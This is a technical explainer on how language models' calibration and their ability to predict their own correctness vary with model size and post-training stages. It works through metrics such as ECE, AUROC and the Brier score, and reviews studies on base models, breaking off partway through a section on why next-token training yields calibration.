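# How language models' prediction of their own correctness changes with scale and post-training

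## What it means for a model to predict its own correctness

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Wrong answers produced this way usually read as well as right ones.

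Since the network computes probabilities at every step, a user might hope to also get an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Such an estimate is a self-assessment. A clinic could use good self-assessments to send doubtful answers to a doctor, and a software agent could use them to decide when to stop and ask a person. Researchers have tested whether self-assessment improves as models grow, and how it changes when developers turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Their results can look contradictory, in large part because they obtain the estimate in different ways and grade it with different scores.

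Confidence also differs from uncertainty. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions. Confidence is an estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be correct, so unlike the spread, it can be checked against an answer key. A model that splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10" is uncertain about wording, but high confidence in its answer may still be justified.

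### Five ways to read the estimate

Take the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", to which the right answer is Thomas Jefferson.

The answer probability is the estimate that takes the least compute. A researcher lists lettered options, such as (A) John Adams, (B) Thomas Jefferson, (C) James Monroe and (D) James Madison, and ends the prompt with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. If the model gives B a probability of 0.72 and the other letters less, its answer is B and its answer probability is 0.72.

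When the model isn't given answer options, its answer is a string of tokens, and the answer's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they have more factors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. This doesn't fix a worse problem, which is that the probability of one answer is split among its different wordings, such as "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson". The probability also depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares token scores for the same answers on their own, after "Answer:" and after "Guess:".

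P(True) avoids the wording problem by having the model judge its own answer. The model first answers the question in its own words. A new prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, "Thomas Jefferson", and asks whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option, perhaps 0.81. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced both this method and P(IK), short for "probability that I know".

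P(IK) needs its own training. For each training question, the researcher samples 30 answers and marks them against the key. If 20 are right, the target for that question is two thirds. An extra output attached to the network then learns to predict the target from the question alone. For the Jefferson question, it might give 0.85 before the model has started to answer. This number estimates how often the model's answers to the question will be right, without assessing the specific answer "Thomas Jefferson". A high value does not always indicate knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

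Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes when asked for it, as in "Thomas Jefferson, 90%". The model generates the 90% as text, like the rest of the reply, so it need not match any of the model's internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes the main variants. The prompt can ask for the answer and confidence in one reply or in two, for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "almost certain", which must then be converted into a number. Tian and colleagues converted phrases using either a survey of 123 people or the accuracy of answers given with each phrase on a separate set of questions. Stated confidence has the practical advantage of requiring only the written reply, since many companies do not reveal token probabilities.

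To measure semantic confidence, a researcher samples many replies to the same question and groups them by meaning. If seven of ten replies name Jefferson in any wording, two name Adams and one names Monroe, semantic confidence is 0.7. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) define it in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* as the probability of the most likely group, and they use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) also groups replies by meaning, but it adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each group and then computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups.

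One question has now produced the values 0.72, 0.81, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.70. These values measure somewhat different things, and a training method could improve one while damaging another. The names used in the literature are not much help in telling them apart, so it is better to go by the procedure. For example, what Tian and colleagues call "label probability" is the share of ten sampled replies that carry the most common meaning, which makes it a semantic confidence.

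Deciding whether an answer is right also requires a procedure. Exact string matching would mark "Jefferson" wrong if the answer key has "Thomas Jefferson". Tian and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether an answer was equivalent to the key. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave this choice implicit and then compare results that rest on different notions of correctness.

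### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, not of a single answer, and it is a weaker requirement than it seems. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

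Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever the absolute level. A model that gave 0.02 to each right answer and 0.01 to each wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be very badly calibrated. Discrimination is what matters for catching errors, but someone weighing the chance of an error against its consequences needs the confidence values themselves to be accurate.

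Three scores recur in the literature. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Form every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and count how often the right one has the higher confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out the rule for ties, which get half credit, so constant confidence scores 0.5:

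AUROC = P(confidence of right answer > confidence of wrong answer) + ½ P(tie)

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, higher for AUROC.

### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.9 on every question. Model B gives 0.95 on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 0.75 on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right.

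All of model A's answers fall in one bin, with accuracy 0.60 and confidence 0.90, so its ECE is 0.30. Every pair is a tie, so the model's AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²) / 100, or 0.33.

Model B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 60% of them, with an accuracy of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.95, and the lower bin holds the other 40%, with an accuracy of 0.15 and a confidence of 0.75. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 0.27, hardly better than model A's. But the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,836 of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and another 528 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is 2,100 / 2,400, or 0.875. The Brier score is 0.25.

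The two models have similarly poor ECE, but a user would much prefer B because checking only its 40 less confident answers would catch 34 of its 40 errors.

Now let model A improve at the task, from 60 right to 80, and go on giving 0.9 every time.

| | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 60 | 0.27 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Model A, more accurate | 80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

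Model A's ECE fell by two thirds because its accuracy moved closer to its confidence, which never changed. Its confidence still carries no more information about which answers are wrong than it did before. Larger models tend to be more accurate, so ECE could fall with model size for this reason alone. Showing a gain in self-knowledge requires a metric such as AUROC.

The Brier score alone is not enough to judge how well a model predicts its own correctness, because it combines three terms, which *EpiCaR* (2026) lists as calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The calibration term is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over answers. Resolution is how far accuracy in the different confidence groups departs from overall accuracy, and it is subtracted because it counts in the model's favour. The uncertainty term depends only on overall accuracy a and equals a(1 − a). For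 model A, the sum is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 at 60 right and 0.01 − 0 + 0.16 at 80 right. Half of the improvement therefore comes from the uncertainty term, which does not depend on confidence. Model B's terms are roughly 0.146 − 0.135 + 0.24. Its calibration, measured by squared gaps, is worse than model A's at the same accuracy, and it scores better overall only because of its resolution.

A model that assigns a confidence of 1 to every answer is a useful reference point. Its ECE and Brier score both equal 1 minus its accuracy, and its AUROC is 0.5. Its ECE is therefore 0.40 at 60% accuracy and 0.10 at 90%. Overconfidence alone cannot produce a higher ECE at the same accuracy, because if no bin is underconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, and mean confidence cannot exceed 1. This makes ECE hard to interpret when it is reported without accuracy. An ECE of 0.10 may be respectable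 in a model that gets half its answers wrong, but in a model that is right 90% of the time, it may mean that the model is certain of every answer.

ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a model gives 0.7 confidence to half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 0.8 to the other half, of which 60% are right. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.20. In a single bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. The abbreviation "AUC" can also mislead. *Just Ask for Calibration* uses it for the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, which is a different quantity from AUROC and rises with the model's overall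 accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a model's probabilities when they are consistently too extreme or not extreme enough. It divides all the logits by one number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, which approach 1/K for each of K options as T grows without limit. A T below 1 sharpens them, and the top option's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero.

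*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that someone who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. With T = 2, four options with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 change to about 0.64, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10. The order of the options stays the same, so the model picks the same answer and its accuracy doesn't change.

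To choose T, the researcher takes a set of questions with known answers that were not used in training and finds the value that makes the right answers most probable. Because T is a single number, the search is fast and overfitting is unlikely, but the method can still fail on a small set. Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model gets every question in the set right, the best-fitting temperature is effectively zero, which makes the model completely certain of its answers.

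Temperature scaling can improve self-assessment only in limited ways. Suppose model A's constant confidence of 0.9 is the probability it assigns to "True" in a true-or-false format, and 60% of its answers are right. A temperature of about 5.4 lowers that probability to 0.6. ECE falls to zero, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because right and wrong answers still get the same confidence. Temperature scaling cannot fix model B's calibration, because its lower group needs to drop from 0.75 to 0.15, and in a two-way choice no temperature can move a probability across 0.5.

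*EpiCaR* describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature. This is true for a two-way probability such as P(True), because rescaling keeps the values in order. With more than two options, temperature can change AUROC, because its effect on the top option's probability depends on how the other options share the remainder. For example, suppose the option probabilities are 0.57, 0.215 and 0.215 for one question and 0.52, 0.47 and 0.01 for another. At T = 2, the top probabilities become about 0.45 and 0.48, which reverses the ranking of the two questions.

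Temperature also controls randomness when a model generates text. At T = 1, the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, so repeated replies agree more often. If the Jefferson answer depended on a single token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling at T = 0.5 would raise semantic confidence from 0.7 to about 0.91 with no change to the model. Semantic confidence therefore means little without the sampling temperature.

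### What each stage of training rewards

Models learn their probabilities in training stages that reward different things. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text, often trillions of tokens. The network assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as maximizing the sum of log P(uᵢ | preceding tokens). The resulting base model will continue a question as readily as answer it.

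Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses written by people or other models. The model is rewarded for reproducing each example response token by token. If an example response contains the unhedged statement that Thomas Jefferson was the third president, the model is trained to imitate it, whether or not it would have answered correctly on its own.

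Preference training works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any response. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the usual way to limit how far the model changes, which is a penalty that grows as its probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The reward is a prediction of human preference, so it reflects correctness to the extent that raters noticed it and cared about it.

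Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but no reward model. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) lists its inputs: a prompt, a preferred response, a non-preferred response and a reference model from before the training. DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with both measured against the reference model. The pairs normally come from a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to generate responses during training.

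Some tasks allow a direct check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that has to pass tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking program. *Tulu 3* applies this training after preference training. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains that the checker typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as an answer the model would give every time, and a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

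Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities of a teacher, which is often a larger model. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) distinguishes off-policy distillation, which uses a fixed body of text that may be the teacher's own output, from on-policy distillation, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores it. In the on-policy version that *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes, the reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the teacher assigns "Jefferson" a probability of 0.9 and the student assigns it 0.6, the reward is about +0.41. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is about −0.41. This trains the student to match the teacher even where the teacher is wrong.

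A released "chat" or "instruct" model has normally been through several of these stages, and van Duijn and colleagues note that companies seldom publish the whole procedure. Comparing such a model with its base model measures the combined effect of the stages. To attribute that effect to RLHF or any other single stage, researchers need checkpoints from between the stages or a training run designed to isolate that stage.

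## Pretrained models compared across sizes

The best-known evidence that self-assessment improves with size comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They compared four base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each pretrained on 850 billion tokens. Other researchers later compared other models and measured confidence in other ways, and some found no improvement with size.

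### Choosing among given answers

Kadavath and colleagues first examined the probabilities models assigned to answers on lettered multiple-choice questions. Their main test was BIG Bench, a collection of tasks from many research groups. They also used MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common misconceptions. On BIG Bench, ECE fell as models grew, and it fell further when the prompt contained five solved questions from the same task (five-shot) instead of none (zero-shot). The larger models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA.

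Larger models also got more questions right, which can lower ECE by itself. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the tasks in BIG Bench, so high accuracy doesn't seem to be enough for good calibration. But they found this by comparing tasks, not models of different sizes, so accuracy may still explain part of the size trend.

Calibration was also worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out its choice in full. The effect was larger when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Both accuracy and calibration dropped sharply. Even the 52B model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. To choose "none of the above" correctly, a model has to identify all the other options as false rather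 than just pick the most plausible one, which is closer to what a user wants from a self-assessment.

For each BIG Bench question, they next took the right answer and a random wrong one and asked the model separately whether each was true or false. Calibration again improved with size. The 52B model was well calibrated over most of the probability range but overconfident near 0 and 1.

### Judging its own answers

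People wrote the answers in those tests. A model's own mistakes may be harder for it to judge, because it tends to produce answers it already rates as likely. Kadavath and colleagues therefore measured P(True) on sampled answers to five kinds of task: trivia questions (TriviaQA), guessing the missing word of a passage (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval).

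P(True) was poorly calibrated zero-shot. Typical answers got values near 0.5, and almost all the arithmetic answers got more than 0.5, whether right or wrong. The 52B model still gave noticeably higher values to right answers than to wrong ones, so discrimination was better than calibration. Adding 20 judged examples from the same task fixed most of the calibration problem but improved AUROC much less. This may be because the examples show roughly how often answers to that kind of task are right, which a model can use to shift all its estimates up or down without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

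Performance also improved when the prompt included five of the model's own sampled answers before the question of whether one of them was correct. If four of the five are "Thomas Jefferson", the prompt contains a rough estimate of semantic confidence. The gain was large for short answers and smaller for maths solutions and programs, where two correct samples can look different.

Most measures of P(True) improved with model size, but the Brier score did not improve on arithmetic, GSM8K or HumanEval. Kadavath and colleagues attribute this to the small models getting almost everything wrong on these tasks. A model that is right 2% of the time can get an excellent Brier score of 0.02 by giving every answer a P(True) of zero, while a model that is right 30% of the time would get 0.30 by doing the same. Small models look well calibrated on such tasks for the same reason.

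The best evidence that larger models are really better at judging correctness comes from an experiment in which models of each size judged answers from models of every size. Larger judges had higher AUROC, and answers from smaller models were easier for every judge to assess. A larger model therefore has a harder task when it judges its own answers. AUROC still rose with size in that case, so the improvement in judgement outweighed the added difficulty.

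### Verification and generation

Kadavath and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the answers with P(True) above 0.5. These answers were substantially more accurate than the full set, and the difference grew with model size. From this they inferred that models' ability to judge answers improves faster than their ability to produce them.

The growing difference is weaker support than it seems, because it can grow even if verification doesn't improve. Suppose models of every size keep 80% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones. A small model that is right 5% of the time would be right on 17% of the answers it keeps, a gain of 12 points. A larger model that is right a third of the time would be right on two thirds of the answers it keeps, a gain of 33 points. Above a third, the gain shrinks again. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that verification improves, but AUROC and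 accuracy have no common unit, so whether verification improves "faster" depends on how one compares them.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) reports a similar trend across several model families, with exceptions. It measures how much a model gains by using its own judgements to select among its answers. Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained nothing with nearly every judging method, even though they could answer some of the questions. Where a judging method worked, a relative measure of the gain grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. Medium and large models always gained when they reasoned in writing before judging. Multiple-choice judgements, which are closer to P(True), sometimes produced no gain even in models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

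Verification may be ahead of generation because models learn it first. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them during training. The models were two sizes from each of four families. All eight learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it, and larger models learned faster. With more training, generation usually caught up, although one 3.8B model still had a gap at the end. For a given fact, verification seems to lead only during one stage of learning. A larger model could have a wider overall lead if it is at that stage for many facts, or a narrower one if it has fully learned most of them. Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers themselves, which avoids the difficulty of a model judging its own mistakes.

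In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained increasingly large models from scratch on a database of linked facts, so they knew exactly which facts the training data contained. Larger error detectors did better on a fixed set of outputs, but errors were harder to detect when a larger model had produced them. Both results agree with the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues in which one model judged another's answers. Whether self-assessment improves with size depends on which effect is stronger, and there is no reason to expect the same balance for every task.

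### Predicting success before answering

The model estimates P(IK) before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to do this on TriviaQA with the 30-sample procedure described earlier, fine-tuning the whole model along with an extra output called a value head. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major benefit in early experiments.

On trivia questions held out from training, the largest models were very well calibrated and the smallest less so. In a harder test, Kadavath and colleagues applied predictors trained only on trivia to arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions, where AUROC generally rose with model size. They also compared training the 52B model on trivia alone with training it on trivia and those three tasks together, with GSM8K in neither training set. In these results, a question counts as known if more than half of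 the model's sampled answers are right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

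The trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score shows that its probabilities were inaccurate. Training on arithmetic cut that score by almost four fifths. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The GSM8K Brier scores are misleadingly good because the model got most of those problems wrong and P(IK) was low for them.

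P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training for it used only bare questions. The 52B model had a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. A separate comparison of two models with different training data tested whether P(IK) measures what a particular model knows or just how hard the question is.

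### Eight models with the same training data

Anthropic did not release its four models, so outside researchers used Pythia, a family of open base models built for research. All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, which makes them good for comparing sizes. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight of them, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on three tasks.

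Zhu and colleagues' first task was next-token prediction, which is what models are trained to do in pretraining. They picked random positions in held-out text and checked whether the model's predicted token was the one that came next. All sizes had an ECE below 0.1, and the smallest and largest differed only slightly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found a similar result with a different test. They adjusted the next-token probabilities of 45 models from Pythia and three other families to improve calibration, then measured how much this reduced the loss on new text. The reduction was always below 0.34%, so there was very little miscalibration to remove.

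Yet larger models are clearly better at predicting text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues explain how both can be true by splitting a model's average loss into three parts:

loss = unavoidable uncertainty + information the model misses + calibration error

Unavoidable uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if a predictor knew the true probabilities. Missed information is information in the preceding text that would help predict the next token but that the model doesn't use. For example, suppose a model ignores the text and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, this model gives it a 5% probability every time and is right 5% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated but almost useless, because it ignores everything in the text that could improve its predictions. If calibration error is close to zero at every size, larger models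 must get their lower loss by missing less information.

For the second task, Zhu and colleagues had models predict the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text. Accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size on this task. As on BIG Bench, the rise in accuracy may explain some of the fall in ECE.

The third task was MMLU, with five solved questions in each prompt. Every Pythia model scored only slightly above chance, which is 25% with four options. ECE still fell steadily with size, and here accuracy can't explain the drop. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models' confidence values covered a narrower and lower range. They suggest that larger models may be more aware of their own capability, even though they still can't answer the questions.

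The larger Pythia models' lower ECE may reflect only a general drop in confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, lowering its confidence reduces its ECE, even if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, at 25% accuracy, a small model with a mean confidence of 0.45 has an ECE of 0.20, and a larger model with a mean confidence of 0.30 has an ECE of 0.05. Spreading probability evenly over the options would bring ECE close to zero, much like always predicting tokens at their overall frequencies. Lower confidence is the right response to questions a model can't answer, so the larger models did improve in that sense. Showing that they also got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones would require a measure of discrimination such as AUROC.

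Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on four other model families. ECE fell steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but LLaMA had outliers. LLaMA-2 was available in only a few sizes, which makes its trend less certain, and FLAN-T5 had been instruction-tuned, so its results are weak evidence about base models.

Zhu and colleagues also followed one model, Pythia 1.4B, through its training. On ordinary text, calibration became good very early and then stayed level while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed, but ECE kept falling, as it had with increasing model size, until it rose at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. They say this rise may be a sign of overfitting, but there were no later checkpoints to test that.

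### Comparisons that found no improvement

In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared three sizes of Google's PaLM model on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, after removing questions with more than one reasonable meaning. The models were given four examples and answered in their own words.

Cole and colleagues measured confidence in several ways, including likelihood and repetition. Likelihood is the probability of the whole answer string. To measure repetition, they sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and calculated the share that matched the model's main answer exactly, apart from capitals and punctuation. Repetition is close to semantic confidence, but it treats "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" as different answers. The last column below gives the largest share of questions a system could answer with 80% accuracy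 if it answered only those with the highest repetition.

| PaLM size | Accuracy | ECE, likelihood | ECE, repetition | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition | Answerable at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16.0% | 0.038 | 0.162 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.8% |
| 62B | 38.8% | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 24.5% |
| 540B | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.843 | 0.830 | 45.4% |

Cole and colleagues summarise this as calibration staying roughly constant. That fits AUROC, which hardly changed while the parameter count grew almost 70-fold, but not ECE. From the smallest model to the largest, the ECE of likelihood nearly quadrupled, while that of repetition fell by more than a third. The models and questions were the same, so whether calibration got worse or better with size depended on the method. On a second dataset that included ambiguous questions, the ECE of likelihood again rose steeply,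 from 0.121 to 0.316, while that of repetition fell from 0.148 to 0.120.

A low ECE can also mean little for the smallest model, which is 16% accurate. Giving every answer zero confidence would produce an ECE of 0.160, slightly better than the 0.162 of repetition. Likelihood may look good because splitting probability among different wordings keeps the likelihood of any one string low, which suits a model that is usually wrong. Low values would be less suitable for a model that is right half the time.

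The last column improves most clearly, from almost no questions to nearly half. This measure matters more than ECE to someone deciding whether to use the system. But since AUROC stayed flat, most of the gain must come from the larger model answering more questions correctly, and little from better detection of wrong answers.

P(True) did worst in this study. For the 540B model on Natural Questions, it had an AUROC of 0.712 and an ECE of 0.242, even though the prompt included the model's own sampled answers, as Kadavath and colleagues had recommended. This suggests that the good absolute results Kadavath and colleagues reported may not carry over to other models and prompts. It doesn't contradict the size trend they found, because Cole and colleagues did not compare P(True) across sizes.

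Nakkiran and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of semantic confidence. They tested base models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems, with up to 10,000 questions from each. For every question, they gave the model five examples, sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning.

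Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a full sentence. This included models with a billion parameters or fewer, although the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was poorly calibrated on GSM8K when it had to answer in full sentences. Developers often don't publish how much data and compute went into a model, so the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. They had expected this because their theory of why base models are calibrated doesn't explicitly depend on size.

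Models that answered few questions correctly were as well calibrated as models that answered many, so the less accurate models must also have had lower semantic confidence. This is a stronger result than Pythia's on MMLU, where accuracy hardly varied and the smaller models were overconfident. But it concerns only calibration and doesn't show how well the models' confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect answers.

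In longer texts, the effect of model size can depend on the kind of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base models by the gap between a model's average uncertainty as it generates text and its average loss on text written by people. The two should be equal if the model's uncertainty is realistic. This measure doesn't involve right and wrong answers. Larger models had smaller gaps on programming problems, but models of different sizes had similar gaps on encyclopedia articles and stories. A simplified theory in the same paper predicts that the gap is proportional to parameter count raised to a power that depends on how many rare items the data contains. For code the predicted power is −0.33, so a model ten times larger should have about half the gap. For the two kinds of prose it is close to zero. The measured trends were fairly close to these predictions.

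### Why the results differ

Few-shot prompting doesn't explain the disagreement, even though it clearly helped the models Kadavath and colleagues tested and may matter more for small models than for large ones. Zhu and colleagues put five examples in their MMLU prompts and found that ECE fell with size, while Nakkiran and colleagues also used five examples and found no such trend.

How confidence is measured explains more. The PaLM results show that likelihood and repetition can give opposite trends for the same models. Using option letters properly also requires a model to compare the options and connect its choice to a symbol. The Pythia models' accuracy on MMLU suggests that they could hardly do this, so their letter probabilities may have reflected habits such as a preference for one letter. Sampling an answer to a trivia question only requires the model to continue the text, as in pretraining.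 A small model may therefore have sensible semantic confidence but poor letter probabilities because it has not mastered the format. P(True) requires an even less familiar skill, which would fit with its poor calibration when the prompt has few examples.

Nakkiran and colleagues treat multiple choice as a special case of semantic calibration, so a base model should be calibrated on multiple-choice questions too. But they assume that the test resembles the text the model was trained on. Lettered exam questions may meet that condition for a large model that has learned the format, but not for a small one. If so, the calibration Kadavath and colleagues measured improved with size partly because larger models handled the question format better, and the improvement should level off once models handle the format well.

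Some of the disagreement also comes from confusing calibration with discrimination. Even if models of all sizes are well calibrated, as Nakkiran and colleagues found, larger ones could still discriminate much better.

The evidence on whether larger pretrained models predict their own correctness better is mixed. AUROC rose with size for P(True) and for P(IK) on unfamiliar tasks, but it stayed flat for likelihood and repetition in PaLM. P(True) and P(IK) both require the model to make an additional judgement, and larger models may be better at that, as they are at most tasks. Likelihood and repetition depend only on how the model distributes probability over its answers. Kadavath and colleagues tested another measure of this second kind, using the entropy of 200 sampled answers to predict whether a model could solve a problem, and on HumanEval its AUROC fell as models grew. Larger models solved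 harder problems but also wrote many different correct programs, so varied answers were no longer a sign of ignorance. Grouping samples by meaning avoids this problem for short answers, but it is much harder to tell when two programs mean the same thing.

Parameter count is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Zhu and colleagues saw MMLU calibration improve with training time as well as with size, and the small models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are newer than Pythia and were pretrained on far more text. A recent half-billion-parameter model might have well-calibrated letter probabilities too. Neither team measured both letter probabilities and semantic confidence on the same base models, so their results don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of training. Sampling answers from the Pythia models and grouping them by meaning would help. If the smallest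 Pythia models were well calibrated on that measure, the lettered format would be the likely cause of their poor MMLU calibration; if not, the amount of training would be the better explanation.

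## Why next-token training should calibrate a model and reward training need not

Nakkiran and colleagues found accurate semantic confidence, or confidence in the meaning of an answer, in nearly all the base models they tested, even though pretraining scores a model only on its next token. Mattei and Loureiro treat calibration on tokens and calibration on meaning as separate properties, so a model with one doesn't automatically have the other. Nakkiran and colleagues have a theory of how next-token training could produce both. The theory depends on the loss used in pretraining and gives no guarantee for models trained on rewards.

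### Miscalibration as a missed gain

Pretraining minimizes log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Log loss is a "proper" loss, so if an event happens 60% of the time, a forecaster who always gives it the same probability gets the lowest average loss by choosing 60%.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its top answer on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. Treating each question as having two outcomes, right or wrong, its average loss in natural logarithms is

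−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

If the model lowered its confidence to 60% on these questions, its loss would be

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

The model could therefore do better at its own training task without learning a single new fact.

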